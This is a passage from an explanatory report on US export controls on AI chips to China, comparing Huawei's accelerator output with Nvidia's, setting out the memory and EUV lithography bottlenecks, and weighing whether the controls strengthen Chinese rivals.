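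| EUV lithography | A laboratory prototype | No working chips |

The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 accelerators, while people familiar with the company's plans put it as high as 400,000. Nvidia expected to make four to five million. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips for a later year, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

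Huawei's chips are also less powerful than Nvidia's, which widens the gap. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and calculated that Nvidia's best chip would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025 to seventeen times in 2027. Under its own plan, Huawei will have no chip that matches the H200 until the end of 2027. McGuire then multiplied performance by volume to compare total computing power. Even on the generous assumption that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

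McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, made these forecasts in December 2025, and they rest on the chips' theoretical speed. Huawei tries to make up for weak individual chips by linking hundreds of them into very large systems. McGuire argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to build many of these systems.

Memory appears to be the tightest limit on Huawei's accelerator output. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 910C accelerator uses two dies, so 1.5 million would have been enough for 750,000. On that estimate, the memory shortage cut Huawei's possible output by more than half, which makes the HBM control of December 2024 one of the most effective. Huawei has announced its own memory design,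 and ChangXin, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, put its fifth-generation process into mass production in September 2026. The worldwide memory shortage also gives ChangXin customers who might otherwise have bought from Samsung or Micron.

Lithography limits Chinese foundries. SMIC surprised Washington in September 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone, made without EUV machines. Older machines need extra exposures, which slow production and ruin more chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who had an interest in reassuring shareholders, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and posed no competitive threat. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen laboratory had built an EUV prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The state aimed to make chips on it by 2028, but people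 close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

### Do the controls create their own rivals?

Critics say the controls strengthen rival Chinese suppliers. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to build its own capacity more effectively, citing Huawei's return with its 2023 phone. Tech Policy Press adds that Chinese companies that once preferred American chips now design software, networks and models around domestic ones. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, as saying he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028.

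McGuire answers that Huawei lacks factories and memory, not customers, a case he repeated in ChinaTalk's interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Both sides can be right, since a company short of factories still gains from a protected market.

They disagree about what would happen if Nvidia sold freely. If Huawei had unsold chips, each Nvidia sale would take revenue from it. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, Nvidia's chips would add to China's computing power and take little from Huawei. Bernstein expects Huawei to hold about half of the Chinese market in 2026, so $12 billion of Huawei sales implies a market of about $24 billion. Huang thinks Chinese customers would spend $50 billion. If both estimates are roughly right, about half of the demand is going unmet, which supports McGuire. However, Huang has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and Beijing evidently kept the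 H200s out because it feared some displacement.

McGuire's warning has also not come true so far. He warned of three million H200s reaching China in 2026, which would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's licensed sales amount to roughly 110,000 chips at most.

The critics' case is stronger over the long term. A few years of Huawei's output cannot show how strongly software written for its chips will lock in customers. It is also unclear how much of that effect the controls caused. Beijing set targets for self-sufficiency in chips in 2015, well before the first restrictions on Huawei, and probably would have pursued them without the controls. The controls may have mattered most for private companies such as Alibaba, which had little reason to buy an inferior chip while Nvidia was a reliable supplier.

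The two sides largely agree on chipmaking tools. ITIF (2025) accuses Washington of hastening China's rise with its chip controls, yet it wants to keep the joint limits with Japan and the Netherlands on EUV and other advanced equipment, because these tools remain a chokepoint for now. A ban on accelerators gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win. A ban on EUV machines also leaves Chinese toolmakers with customers, but they have no EUV machine to sell, so this limit should last longer. If the Shenzhen project meets the dates its own people consider realistic, the EUV limit will hold until about 2030, and longer for production at a scale that could compete with TSMC.
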